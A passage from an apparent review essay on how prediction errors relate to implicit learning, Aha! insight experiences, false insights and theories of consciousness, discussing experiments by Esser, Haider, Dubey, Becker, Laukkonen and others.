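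The blocks seemed to produce a difference in feeling, but at 22 trials each they had not led to explicit knowledge. Esser and Haider suspected that blocks of this length were too short for a search to succeed, so they lengthened them to 88 trials in a third experiment with 64 students. The group with blocks now predicted 42% of the keys correctly, and the mixed group 23%; chance was 20%. Only the group with blocks bet more on its correct predictions than on its wrong ones.

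The researchers conclude that the change in fluency set off a search, but they did not measure fluency with the longer blocks. The mixed group's response times also showed no sign of sequence learning during training, so this group may have learned less to begin with. Finally, the researchers added ten people to each group after the first 22 in the mixed group showed no reliable learning in the prediction test, which can produce false positives.

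Even if both groups learned by the same simple rule, equal practice would not have given them equally strong knowledge at every moment. Suppose a learner uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, to track how strongly each key predicts its regular successor, which always follows on regular trials and one time in five on random ones. With mixed trials, the expectation fluctuates around 0.6. With blocks of 22, each step of the sequence comes up only three or four times before the material changes, and the expectation swings between about 0.52 and 0.68. With blocks of 88, each step comes up about 15 times, and the range widens to between about 0.34 and 0.86.

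If people could report a sequence once the expectation passed 0.8, the strengthening account would predict explicit knowledge with blocks of 88 but not with blocks of 22, which is the pattern Esser and Haider found. The exact figures depend on the learning rate, but longer blocks always produce higher peaks. The check that both groups had learned equally came from the experiment with short blocks, where the peaks would have been similar.

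Searching for a pattern would also be easier with long blocks. Someone who suspects a pattern can check it against nearly 15 uninterrupted repetitions, but with mixed trials they would rarely see even one complete repetition. The mixed group may have felt that something was odd, searched and given up. Esser and Haider consider this unlikely because the mixed group did not begin to discover the sequence in the final test, when all the trials were regular. But people who had given up might not have resumed the search.

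### What a sudden speed-up means

People who can report the sequence often became much faster suddenly during training. At that point they seem to stop reacting to each stimulus and start following a plan. In an earlier experiment, Haider and colleagues interrupted people immediately after such a drop in response time, and all of them could name the rule. Other researchers found increased activity in the prefrontal cortex, and stronger coupling between distant brain areas, around the time of the drop. The drop therefore looked like the moment of insight.

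*The interplay between unexpected events and behavior* (Lustig, Esser and Haider, 2021) tested whether the drop is needed for awareness or only results from it. Online participants caught a cartoon mouse that appeared in one of six squares, in a repeating order. The mouse appeared either 200 or 800 milliseconds after the squares, and participants had half a second to press the correct key. In one group, the short and long waits came in blocks of 60, so people could time their responses in advance. In the other group, the waits varied unpredictably, which made it risky to respond from memory without looking.

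Of the 54 people with predictable waits, 72% showed a sudden drop, compared with 41% of the 62 with unpredictable waits. Yet about the same share of each group had mainly explicit knowledge (69% and 61%). Among the 36 people with unpredictable waits who showed no drop, 17 had explicit knowledge. Lustig and colleagues conclude that the drop shows people deciding to use their knowledge, not acquiring it.

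However, the test of knowledge came only after training and consisted of another 150 trials of the same task without time pressure, so some people may have discovered the sequence during the test. The experiment also didn't test whether surprise matters, because the researchers expected the long waits to give both groups a surprising urge to respond early.

The result does show that speed is an unreliable guide to when someone becomes aware of a rule. This affects the brain recordings, which researchers aligned to the drop, and the experiment by Schwager and colleagues, who used the drop along with interviews to decide who had found a sequence early. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, addressed this problem by varying explicit knowledge separately from the opportunity to use it. They used a model of response times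 to study which stages of a response, such as recognising the stimulus or choosing a key, benefit from implicit and explicit knowledge. Their study concerns how people use this knowledge rather than how they acquire it.

A sudden insight is also compatible with gradual strengthening. Esser and colleagues acknowledge that a slowly improving memory could become reportable abruptly when it crosses a threshold.

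### Brain responses to a broken sequence

If implicit and explicit knowledge are different in kind, the brain may respond differently to violations of each. Eimer, Goschke and colleagues used EEG to look for such a difference in *Explicit and Implicit Learning of Event Sequences* (1996). In their first experiment, 16 people pressed keys in response to four letters that followed a repeating ten-step sequence. In half of the repetitions, a wrong letter replaced an expected one. People took 510 milliseconds to respond to wrong letters and 432 to expected ones.

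Wrong letters also produced a larger N2, a negative wave measured between 240 and 340 milliseconds after the letter. The increase appeared in both the seven people with explicit knowledge and the nine others. It tended to be larger in those with explicit knowledge, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Wrong letters had no effect on the P3, the later positive wave that includes the P3b.

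The division into groups was rough. Only four of the 16 people noticed no regularity, so at least five of the nine "implicit" learners had noticed something by the end. In a second experiment, with 28 people and a wrong letter in every repetition, the effects were larger in people with explicit knowledge. When a wrong letter appeared, these people's brains briefly began to prepare the response to the letter they had expected.

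Later studies disagreed about whether the N2 requires explicit knowledge. Fu, Bin and colleagues (2013), in *Learning without consciously knowing*, thought this was because researchers had grouped parts of the sequence that people had learned implicitly with parts they had not learned at all. If half of the supposedly implicit parts are unlearned, any response to violations of the other half will be harder to detect.

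Students trained on a sequence in which the previous two letters determined the next one 87.5% of the time. Afterwards, they saw two letters and chose the letter that had usually followed them. In a second test, they chose one that had rarely followed. The researchers counted a student's knowledge of part of the sequence as explicit if she chose the usual letter clearly more often in the first test than in the second, and as implicit if she had become faster at that part but could not control her answers about it.

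In the 19 students analysed, violations of explicitly known parts produced a larger N2 and a larger P3. To study implicit knowledge, the researchers excluded nine students whose learning might have been partly explicit. In the remaining ten, violations of implicitly known parts produced a larger N2 during the second half of training, but not a larger P3. A Bayes factor of 0.28 favoured no P3 effect over an effect of the expected size.

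This resembles the results of the local-global test, where an early response can occur without awareness of the rule but a later one usually requires it. However, the evidence for the implicit N2 comes from ten people and depends on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for what counted as learning. When Fu and colleagues compared all the parts that students knew explicitly with all the other parts, as earlier researchers had done, they found no N2 effect for the parts not known explicitly.

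The P3 may not indicate noticing either. Someone who knows which letter comes next can prepare the matching key, and has to cancel that response when a different letter appears. Fu and colleagues suggest that the P3 reflects this control. In their recordings it was strongest over the front and middle of the head, unlike a typical P3b. They also didn't ask students whether they had noticed each wrong letter. Students could have missed one despite knowing the sequence, or felt themselves stumble without knowing it.

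### Surprise at one's own performance

When a letter breaks the sequence, the person's prediction of that letter is wrong. The letter also slows her down, which can make her prediction of her own performance wrong too. According to the Unexpected Event Hypothesis, only this second error starts a search. She could therefore learn the whole sequence from errors about letters without becoming aware of it, if she never noticed that her own responses had changed. Noticing that change is a form of metacognition, because she has to compare how she is doing with how fast, accurate or fluent she expects to be.

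Esser and colleagues propose that a learner's response to a change in her performance depends on how far it differs from what she expected and how firm her expectation was. If she gets slightly faster, she can put it down to practice and adjust what she expects of herself. If she had little idea how well she would do, even a large change may lead only to an adjustment. But if she was confident of her usual speed and suddenly becomes much slower, she has more reason to ask whether the task has changed, and is likely to start searching for an explanation.

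Cleeremans's later theory also requires the brain to monitor itself, but gives prediction errors the opposite role. A second network learns to predict when the first is right, and awareness grows as its errors shrink. In the Unexpected Event Hypothesis, a large error in predicting one's own performance comes first and awareness of the rule follows. Researchers could test this by asking people throughout training to predict their own speed and accuracy. If Cleeremans is right, people should become able to report the sequence as these predictions improve, whereas if Esser and colleagues are right, they should tend to discover it soon after a prediction fails badly.

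His theory also doesn't fully explain how people get from knowing that their answers are right to knowing why. Someone may bet confidently on the next key because it feels right, yet be unable to say that the keys repeat every six steps. A deliberate search more easily explains how they learn the rule.

There is little direct evidence that people monitor themselves in the way the hypothesis requires. In Esser and Haider's second experiment, people's judgements of fluency correlated only weakly (0.22) with how much faster they had been on the regular trials. Speed may be a poor measure of what people feel, or people may be largely unaware of such small changes. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge having no direct proof that switching sequences worked by making people notice their own slowing. Ratings of surprise after unusually fast or slow responses would help, although asking for them might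 prompt people to search.

In *The transition from implicit to explicit knowledge representations in implicit sequence learning*, Lustig (2022) created unexpected events using perceptible effects of people's key presses rather than changes in speed. These events influenced how much explicit knowledge people developed, but had little influence on their implicit knowledge. Surprise may therefore affect whether people discover what they have learned without affecting how well they learn it. Because these effects are both events in the world and consequences of the person's own actions, the result doesn't show whether the surprise has to be about oneself. An experimenter could test this by showing people equally surprising changes on the screen, some caused by their key presses and some not.

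## Is the "Aha!" moment a response to a prediction error?

People sometimes discover a hidden sequence all at once, and they often solve puzzles this way too. Suppose someone reads the words "pine", "crab" and "sauce" and has to think of one word that goes with all three. For several seconds nothing fits. Then "apple" comes to mind, and she feels sure of it before checking it against each word. Psychologists call this kind of solution an insight, and the feeling that comes with it the Aha! experience. They usually divide the feeling into four parts: suddenness, pleasure, certainty and surprise.

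The surprise is puzzling because the same three words are still on the page, and the answer came from the solver's own memory. If her surprise follows a prediction error, the failed prediction can't have been about the next stimulus.

Researchers mostly study insight with short puzzles. Scientific American's *The Brain Science of Elusive 'Aha! Moments'* explains that difficult brainteasers could not be used to record brain activity, for statistical reasons. Besides word triplets, researchers use riddles, anagrams and two-tone images. A two-tone image is a photograph of, say, a snail, reduced to pure black and white. Most people see only meaningless blots until they suddenly recognise the snail.

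*Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that some of the work of solving a puzzle happens without the solver noticing. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. An unobtrusive hint helped them think of swinging one string like a pendulum. In later experiments, people had more insights about anagrams when the experimenter had flashed the solution too briefly for them to see.

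### Solving a problem sooner than expected

Rachit Dubey and colleagues first circulated their theory of insight in 2021 and published it as *Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026). They propose that the failed prediction is about the solver herself. While she works on a puzzle, she also keeps track of how able she is to solve it and how long it will take. She has an Aha! experience when the answer comes much sooner than she expected. In words:

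metacognitive prediction error = time she expected to need − time she needed

If two people each solve an anagram in 20 seconds, but one expected to take 90 seconds and the other 25, their prediction errors are +70 and +5 seconds. According to the theory, the first person should have the stronger Aha! experience. A third person, who expects to take 30 seconds and takes 90, has an error of −60 seconds and should have no Aha! experience, even though she found the answer.

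The theory also explains why insight is pleasant. Dubey and colleagues compare the error to the one that dopamine neurons signal when a reward is better than expected, since the solver discovers that she is more capable than she had realised. If the first solver learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.1, her error is 70 seconds and her learning is the 7-second drop in the time she expects to need for the next anagram of the same kind, to 83 seconds. The Aha! experience may count as noticing the error, although she may notice only that the answer feels wonderful, without realising that she had expected to take longer.

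Two large preregistered experiments on problem solving found the link the theory predicts. In the anagram experiment, reported in 2021, people saw each anagram for one second and estimated how long they would take to solve it, from zero to three minutes. They then solved it and rated their Aha! experience from 1 to 7. People gave higher ratings when they beat their estimates by more.

This correlation has a weakness, because the time a person needed is part of the error. Quick solutions tend to feel more like insights, so the error would rise with the Aha! ratings even if people's estimates had no effect on how they felt. A better test would compare solutions that took equally long but differed in how long people had expected them to take. Experimenters could do this by telling some people that most solvers need two minutes and others that most need twenty seconds.

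Some evidence separates the effect of speed from that of expectation. In 2019, Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that chess players solved a puzzle about a checkerboard faster than other people, but reported less pleasure, surprise and suddenness. If speed alone produced these feelings, the chess players should have reported more of them. The prediction-error theory can explain the result if the chess players expected to do well, though they may also have recognised the type of problem and worked through it step by step.

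### Which parts of the feeling follow the error?

A single Aha! rating cannot show whether the error affects the whole experience or only part of it, so researchers in a 2024 online experiment asked about each part separately. They also changed the prediction from how long a puzzle would take to whether people would solve it.

The 39 participants first saw 60 word triplets for two seconds each and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to solve each one. After an unrelated task, they had up to 45 seconds to solve each triplet. To calculate the prediction error for a solved triplet, the researchers rescaled its rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted it from 1, the value assigned to a solution. Someone who rated a triplet 2 and then solved it had an error of 0.75, while someone who rated it 5 and solved it had an error of zero.

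| Part of the experience | As the error grew | Compared with wrong answers, right answers felt |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Rose | Less surprising |
| Pleasure | No reliable change | More pleasant |
| Certainty | No reliable change | More certain |
| Suddenness | Fell slightly | More sudden |

Only surprise behaved as the theory predicts. Suddenness fell where the researchers had expected it to rise, mainly because of puzzles that people solved within a few seconds. The researchers suggest that an easy triplet activates its answer automatically, so people expect to solve it and the answer also seems to appear suddenly.

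Certainty, suddenness and pleasure also tended to rise and fall together, but surprise tended to be lower when they were higher. The error about solvability therefore explains an important part of the Aha! experience if we count surprise as essential to it, but little if we mean mainly a sudden, pleasant certainty.

Even the result for surprise has another possible explanation. The researchers analysed only puzzles that people believed they had solved, so the error was just the earlier rating reversed. Triplets that look hard may have stranger answers, and participants rated how surprising "the solution result" seemed, which some may have taken to mean the word itself. The researchers corrected for solution time, but that doesn't fully remove differences in how strange the answers were.

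The lack of an effect on pleasure is also weak evidence, since participants could only say whether they had felt pleasure, not how much. People may also differ in whether insight gives them pleasure. According to Drexel University's *Aha! + Aaaah*, an imaging study by Yongtaek Oh, John Kounios and colleagues found that insight triggers a burst of activity in the brain's reward system, but only in some people.

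An earlier experiment changed people's expectations directly. Participants solved eight problems, and in two of the three groups the same approach worked for the first seven. As these groups came to expect the solution, they found it less surprising. They also found it less pleasant, though this effect was less consistent. The eighth problem needed a new approach, and surprise and pleasure rose again in the group whose problems had also looked alike. Suddenness and certainty showed no consistent pattern. This is stronger evidence that expectations affect surprise, but participants had learned what kind of answer to expect, not how capable they were.

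### When accumulated errors collapse

*A novel framework to link insight to general brain mechanisms* (Becker, Davis and Cabeza, 2025) begins with errors about the puzzle rather than errors about the solver. In its account, the brain uses past experience to model the puzzle and predict how its elements should fit together. These predictions keep failing, so errors accumulate. Then the brain restructures the model, most of the errors disappear at once, and the person is surprised by how suddenly the solution came.

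This account keeps the metacognitive error but treats it as a consequence of the collapse. The strength of the feeling should then depend on the largest single drop in error. Suppose two people look at a two-tone image of a snail, and each begins with 20 units of error because their brains cannot explain the blots. One recognises the snail gradually, and her error falls from 20 to 15, 10, 5 and finally 2. The other's error stays at 20 for three more steps and then drops to 2. Both end with the same understanding and the same remaining error, but the largest single drop is 5 for the first person and 18 for the second, so the second should have the stronger Aha! experience.

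Becker, Davis and Cabeza (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of insight*, tested this in a preregistered online experiment. They showed people the same degraded images becoming clear either gradually or in a rapid change near the end. People reported stronger Aha! experiences when the change was rapid.

If the rapid change also made people recognise the object later, the result is hard for Dubey and colleagues to explain, because a late answer should produce a smaller error. They could reply that people staring at an image that makes no sense begin to expect a longer wait, so a late answer still comes sooner than expected. A simpler possibility is that participants were reporting what happened on the screen, since suddenness is part of what people mean by an Aha! experience and the picture did change suddenly in one condition. A two-tone image that never changes is a better test because any sudden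 change has to happen in the viewer.

### Insight and later memory

People remember a solution better when it came with an insight. *The neural basis of the insight memory advantage* (Becker and Cabeza, 2025) also attributes this to a prediction error. In this account, the hippocampus detects the error and then works with part of the prefrontal cortex to update the person's expectations, which strengthens the memory.

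In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) used a brain scanner to look for this process. They showed 31 people 120 two-tone images for ten seconds each. Participants pressed a button when they recognised the object, rated the suddenness, pleasure and certainty of the solution, and chose the object's category. Five days later they saw the images again, mixed with 60 new ones. A solution counted as remembered only if they recognised the image, recalled having solved it and named the object.

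When people identified an object correctly, their odds of remembering the solution were about twice as high after a strong insight as after a weak one. Strong insights also came faster, with a median of 2.7 seconds versus 5.1, so the pictures may have been easier. But the link between insight and memory remained after the researchers accounted for solution time, and they found it again in a separate preregistered experiment.

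The researchers compared brain activity half a second after an image appeared with activity at the button press. In two visual areas that help people recognise objects, the pattern of activity changed more when the insight was stronger. The pattern also became more meaningful, which the researchers tested using two artificial neural networks, one trained on pictures and the other on text. If a network represented a dog and a snail as more alike than a dog and a doorknob, the brain's responses to those images should differ in the same way. The match between brain and network improved more from before the solution to after it when people reported a stronger insight.

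The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the front of the hippocampus were also more active during stronger insights. Greater activity in the front of the hippocampus went along with better memory, but mainly when the insight was strong. Of the three ratings, only suddenness explained this pattern. Becker and colleagues interpret it as the effect of a prediction error, because a meaningless image unexpectedly becomes meaningful.

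That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure a prediction, because nobody asked the participants what they expected to see or how soon they expected to see it. The insight score also left out surprise, the only part of the experience that had varied with the prediction error in the 2024 experiment. The results suggest that a large change in how the brain represents an image goes with a strong feeling of insight and a lasting memory. They are weaker evidence that the person's expectations caused any of the three. The researchers add that participants forgot few of the solutions that came with strong insights, which made it hard to compare remembered and forgotten ones.

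Their 2026 study also measured pupil size and examined the systems that control arousal. Starting about two seconds before people pressed the button, activity in visual and prefrontal areas changed more steeply when the insight was stronger. Pupils widened in the same period. Parts of the brain's dopamine and noradrenaline systems also responded more when the Aha! experience was stronger. In a statistical model, the steep change in activity, the hippocampal response and these signs of arousal jointly accounted for the strength of the experience.

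The recordings don't show when the solution became conscious, because people need time to make sure of an answer and press a button. They therefore don't establish that the brain solves the puzzle two seconds before the person knows. The wider pupils could also reflect effort or the excitement of success.

He and Mack (2026), in *Exploring the effects of self-generated and induced insight on incidental memory*, raise a more direct challenge. They cite a study in which people either solved a problem themselves or saw its solution at a time they expected. Both kinds of insight improved memory for incidental material equally, although the expected solutions should have caused smaller prediction errors. He and Mack therefore designed an experiment in which participants also see solutions at unexpected times. After each insight, participants see pictures of household objects, which they must later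 recognise.

The challenge is stronger against the view that the "Aha!" moment responds to an error about timing than against the view that it responds to a sudden drop in errors about the puzzle. A person may know exactly when a solution will appear but not what it will be. When she sees "apple", three words that did not fit together suddenly do, so Becker and Cabeza could still expect a large drop in error. To test their account, an experimenter would also have to vary how unexpected the answer is.

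### False insights

An insight can feel like the discovery of a truth even when the answer is wrong. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to produce such errors. They gave 150 students a list of related words to memorise, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then four anagrams. For one of these, the lure, the researchers arranged the letters of "endanger" to look like "gardener", which fits the list.

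Students reported an Aha! experience with a wrong answer on 37% of the lures, compared with 7 to 9% of the other anagrams. The lures produced more wrong answers, but that explains only part of the difference. Going by the reported averages, about 44% of the failures on lures came with an Aha! experience, compared with 14% of the failures on anagrams of random words. The false insights were almost as strong as the true ones, with an average intensity of 5.8 out of 10 compared with 6.1.

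"Gardener" and "endanger" share seven of their eight letters, so on Becker and Cabeza's account, "gardener" would remove most of the error about the letters, and the list would make it seem an even better fit. A large drop in error is enough for an Aha! experience, even if some error remains. The theory of Dubey and colleagues also allows for false insights, because someone who believes she has solved an anagram sooner than expected will be pleasantly surprised even if she is wrong.

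Laukkonen and colleagues propose that people trust the feeling because it works as a "Eureka heuristic", a quick rule for choosing which ideas to take seriously. When an idea results from unconscious work, the person isn't aware of the reasoning behind it. The feeling indicates how well the idea fits what she already knows, so she can act on it before checking it. This is useful if her knowledge is reliable, but a misleading list of words can make a wrong answer fit.

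The heuristic is useful only if insights are usually right, and in laboratory puzzles they are. In experiments that Carola Salvi and her coworkers published in 2016, 92% of solutions with an insight were correct, according to a calculation by Laukkonen and colleagues. In another experiment, people squeezed a device when they had an insight. They unintentionally squeezed harder during more intense insights, and harder squeezes went with more accurate answers. But easy puzzles tend to produce both correct answers and strong Aha! experiences, so the feeling may add less information than these results suggest. Laboratory puzzles also have one right answer that fits neatly, while a neat fit is less reliable evidence for a political opinion or a scientific theory.

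If people use the feeling to judge ideas, an Aha! experience about one thing might make something else seem true. Laukkonen's group tested this by scrambling a word in a statement, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". According to MindBlog's *The dark side of Eureka* (2021), the 300 participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was especially large, about 0.6 standard deviations, when they also reported an Aha! experience.

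The group found a similar effect for beliefs that are hard to prove, such as "free will is a powerful illusion", in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In one experiment, some participants had to wait ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the whole statement. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* reports that the Aha! experience raised truth ratings only without the delay. However, the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, so the evidence that timing matters is weak. In PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity*, Laukkonen warns that insight is like a light that makes ideas seem trustworthy but "is only an inference, not a fact".

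These experiments support the heuristic but do not fully isolate the effect of the Aha! feeling, because the researchers could choose who received an anagram but not who solved it or had an Aha! experience. A statement may be easier to read when its anagram is easy to solve, and people could mistake that ease for truth without relying on insight.

Laukkonen and colleagues also propose an explanation for why surprise can vary separately from the pleasure and confidence that come with an insight. In predictive processing, the brain gives more weight to an error signal that it expects to be reliable, and this expected reliability is called "precision". They attribute the surprise to the prediction error itself, and the pleasure and confidence to its precision. They published this proposal a year before the experiment in which surprise varied with the error while pleasure and certainty varied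 with accuracy. The result fits the proposal well, but the experiment didn't measure precision, and the absence of an effect in 39 people is not strong support for a theory.

### Insight compared with an unexpected tone

With an odd tone, the change in sound can cause part of the brain's response. A two-tone image stays the same while the viewer's interpretation changes, so the brain's response at the moment of recognition must come from a change in the viewer. That response may still reflect relief or the decision to press a button rather than a prediction error.

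Insight can separate the size of an error from the feeling of surprise, which an odd tone cannot do. If the error about the puzzle collapses as Becker and Cabeza propose, the viewer is most surprised when the error is smallest, like the woman who sees an elephant on her lawn. While the error was large, the viewer may have felt only confused or stuck. The current error would therefore be a poor guide to what she felt, and a researcher would do better to measure how fast the error changes or how far it departs from what she expected of herself.

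This second possibility makes insight especially relevant to noticing. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) applies the term "metacognitive feelings" to feelings about a person's own mental processes and capacities, such as having a word on the tip of her tongue. If Dubey and colleagues are right, the surprise in an insight is also a metacognitive feeling. The brain can detect an odd tone by comparing it with earlier tones, but a person can be surprised at solving a problem so soon only if she had a prediction about her own abilities.

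Most insight experiments, however, depend on people reporting their solutions, so they lack the comparison that makes the tone experiments useful. They compare strong feelings with weak ones, and cannot show what happens when a solution forms and the person never notices it. To find out, researchers would need to detect the solution in her behaviour while she still believes she is stuck, for instance by testing whether she reads the word "apple" unusually fast.

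## Why might consciousness go with surprise?

If a brain can solve a puzzle while the person still believes she is stuck, it isn't obvious what noticing adds. Most theories of consciousness suggest an answer, and several of those answers involve surprise. These theories differ on whether an unexpected event makes someone conscious, only changes what she is conscious of, or does neither until her brain represents that it was wrong.

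### New tasks and practised ones

In his 1956 lectures "Mind and Matter", the physicist Erwin Schrödinger hypothesized that consciousness goes with learning and that know-how is unconscious. He observed that a series of events drops out of consciousness if it repeats often enough in the same way. A man can walk his usual route to work while thinking about something else. If roadworks block his usual crossing, he becomes aware of the obstacle and the detour, though not of the rest of the walk. If the roadworks stay, the detour fades from his awareness too. Schrödinger compared consciousness to a tutor who leaves the pupil alone once he knows the task, but stressed that this was only a metaphor.

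Schrödinger gives a biological reason, that what matters to an organism is learning the right response to situations that recur. This explains why organisms learn, but not why learning should be conscious, and people who get faster at a sequence they cannot report seem to be learning without awareness. Schrödinger could reply that they are conscious of the task while they learn, but that would link consciousness to doing the task rather than to what they learn from it.

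Another difficulty, illustrated by one of his own stories, is that a change in the situation is not enough to make someone aware of it. A mathematician went upstairs to change his collar as guests arrived for a party, and his wife later found him in bed with the lights off. Taking off the old collar had set off his bedtime routine. The guests were an obvious departure from an ordinary night, but their presence did not interrupt the routine.

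The psychologist Bernard Baars turned the idea into a theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). He argues that people are conscious of an event only if it is informative, meaning that it reduces their uncertainty among alternatives that their existing knowledge leaves open. An event is uninformative if they can predict it completely, because no alternatives remain, or if nothing they know fits it, because they cannot make sense of it. Baars illustrates the second case with a black-and-white photograph of a Dalmatian in a park, in which most people see only spots until they get a hint about what to look for. He rejects the simpler view that consciousness requires a mismatch with expectation, because a mismatch makes sense only against a background that stays as expected.

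Baars uses "information" loosely and chooses not to quantify it, so he could mean either surprisal or Bayesian surprise. Neither fits the television that shows only static, whose surprisal stays high while its Bayesian surprise falls towards zero. Baars requires that the brain be able to use the input to reduce its uncertainty, which sounds more like Bayesian surprise. In that case the static should fade from awareness, but people go on seeing it. If he means surprisal, people should stay conscious of the static, but it no longer requires the adaptation that he says conscious events always require.

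### Gray's comparator

In 1995, the neuropsychologist Jeffrey Gray suggested that the contents of consciousness are the outputs of a comparator, a system that checks the current state of the perceptual world against a predicted state from moment to moment. He placed it in the hippocampus and the structures connected to it. According to Closer To Truth, Gray argued in a 2004 book that conscious perception comes too late to control the action in progress, but brings novelty and mismatch from all the senses together in one display, which unconscious control systems can use to do better next time. For example, someone who puts her foot down for a step that isn't there may recover her balance before she is aware of stumbling, but the awareness helps her on the next staircase.

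Gray's theory ties everything people are conscious of to a comparison with a prediction. It does not imply that they are conscious only of unexpected things, because a comparison has a result whether or not it finds a mismatch. *Consciousness beyond the comparator* (1995) objects that a system can decide between match and mismatch without any experience. The anaesthetised hippocampus responds to rare tones, and if that is a response to a mismatch, it is an example of comparison without consciousness in the structure Gray chose as the comparator.

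In his reply, *Consciousness and its (dis)contents*, Gray separates consciousness as such from its contents. This lets him say that the comparator selects what an already conscious person is conscious of, so his theory is no longer refuted if the comparator itself is unconscious. But the change seriously limits the theory, which now explains why surprising things might enter consciousness but not why consciousness exists at all.

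### Broadcasting the violation

Baars's larger theory was the first version of global workspace theory. As Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) describe the theory in *Consciousness science*, the mind consists of specialised modules that work unconsciously, and a stimulus becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. In the brain, a signal that passes a threshold sets off "ignition", a burst of self-sustaining activity across distant areas of the cortex.

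On this theory, the brain has a module ready to deal with a familiar event, but a new event may need several modules that don't usually work together. The brain can't tell in advance which ones, so it broadcasts the event to every module. Violations that a single module can resolve should therefore stay unconscious. The local-global test fits this prediction well, because the response to a broken global rule usually depends on awareness and the early response to a changed tone does not. The theory would be in doubt if the brain could resolve an unfamiliar violation by combining knowledge from several distant systems without any broadcast.

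But broadcasting an unexpected event differs from broadcasting the fact that it was unexpected. When a rare tone enters the workspace, the person hears it, but she notices a violation only if the mismatch between the tone and her expectation enters too. Cleeremans and colleagues point out that the theory is "first-order", meaning a state can be conscious without the brain representing that it is in that state. In principle, then, the workspace could broadcast every rare tone without the person noticing that any of them was rare.

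### Representing one's own error

Higher-order theories hold that a perceptual state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state in some way. Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, built a computational model of this kind. Its lower level estimates what is on a screen, and its upper level estimates only whether anything is there. "Present" covers many possible contents, unlike "absent", which covers only one.

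This asymmetry connects awareness with Bayesian surprise. Suppose a viewer expects a blank screen half the time, stripes tilted left a quarter of the time, and stripes tilted right a quarter of the time. If she becomes 90% sure that the screen is blank and splits the rest evenly between the two tilts, her beliefs about what is on the screen shift by 0.74 bits. If she becomes 90% sure that something is there, with 85% on a left tilt and 5% on a right one, they shift by 1.30 bits. The difference comes from her beliefs about the tilt, because her beliefs about whether anything is there shift by 0.74 bits in both cases. Fleming's simulations show the same pattern, and he suggests that the larger shift may explain why ignition accompanies reports of seeing something.

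In this model, the viewer's surprise results from what she concludes and does not cause her awareness. The surprise also depends on what she expected. If the screen is blank only one time in ten, the same 90% confidence in a blank shifts her beliefs by 2.54 bits, compared with 1.01 bits for the left tilt. If ignition reflects this shift, it should be stronger when she sees nothing than when she sees the stripes. If it still appeared only when she saw the stripes, Fleming's explanation of ignition would be wrong, though higher-order theories in general could still be right.

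The upper level represents that something is there, not that a prediction failed. To notice a violation, such a system would need another state that represents its own error, much as the Unexpected Event Hypothesis requires people to register a change in their own performance. Without that state, even an enormous error should go unnoticed. It would count against this extension if a person still noticed violations after losing the brain areas that monitor her own processing. Fleming expects that silencing the areas behind awareness might remove awareness but leave performance intact. But he adds that failing to find this would not be surprising, because other areas may do the same job, and this makes the theory harder to refute.

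### Errors that nobody needs to feel

Predictive processing links experience to the prediction rather than the error. On this theory, perception is the process of finding the hypothesis that best predicts the input, as Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception*. A person experiences the winning hypothesis. Error signals help select it, but she doesn't need to feel them. Each signal carries specific information about how the input differed from the prediction, rather than serving as a general alarm.

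An error therefore affects experience by changing the hypothesis, and most errors should pass unnoticed. This fits the example of the woman who sees an elephant on her lawn, since she experiences an elephant rather than a mismatch. A case in which a leftover error made a scene feel wrong without changing the person's interpretation of it at all would count against the theory. A defender could answer that "something is wrong here" is a higher-level hypothesis. Researchers would then need independent evidence that the brain had adopted that hypothesis, because otherwise the answer could explain away any counterexample.

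The neural evidence is also less direct than it seems. Part of the brain's response to the omission of an expected stimulus may come from neurons that carry the prediction, even though the response looks like a pure error signal. Walsh and colleagues point out that if the brain simply subtracts its prediction from the input, a missing stimulus leaves a negative remainder, and neurons cannot fire at a negative rate.

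### Felt uncertainty

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, argues that all such theories should start with feeling instead. People can perceive and remember things unconsciously, but an unfelt feeling makes no sense, so he takes feeling to be the basic form of consciousness. He locates it in the upper brainstem, because small injuries there can cause coma, whereas children born without a cerebral cortex still smile, laugh and fuss in ways that suit the situation.

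One account links surprise to consciousness through the body's needs. Reflexes keep a person's temperature and blood gases within safe limits as long as her surroundings are roughly what evolution prepared her for. In a burning building, automatic breathing no longer works, and she has to find out by trial and error what does. She can judge how she is doing from the feeling of suffocation before it is too late. On this account, rising uncertainty about meeting a need feels bad and falling uncertainty feels good. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* quotes Solms's summary that "consciousness is *felt uncertainty*".

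Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, add that a person feels only the needs that currently have priority. Someone giving a long lecture may not feel her full bladder until the end, when she can do something about it. The theory does not require her to represent her uncertainty as such, and Solms and colleagues note in a footnote that their agent does not do so.

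This uncertainty differs from the surprisal of a single event. A left tilt on the four-hundredth trial still carries 2 bits of surprisal, but no bodily need depends on it, so Solms's theory gives no reason why it should feel like anything. The theory therefore has trouble explaining why trivial oddities startle people. A defender could count curiosity as a need, but then almost any surprise would bear on a need.

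*Conscious experience and emotion* objects that Solms gives consciousness too narrow a role, since people often seek certainty, stability and calm. His account can explain this, because it holds that falling uncertainty feels good. A better counterexample is a hungry person with dinner in front of her, who still feels hungry even though she knows exactly how to meet her need. Solms himself also reports another reading of the brainstem evidence, which is that the brainstem may enable consciousness, as a power supply enables a radio, without producing what a person is conscious of.

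### Open-ended learning and planning

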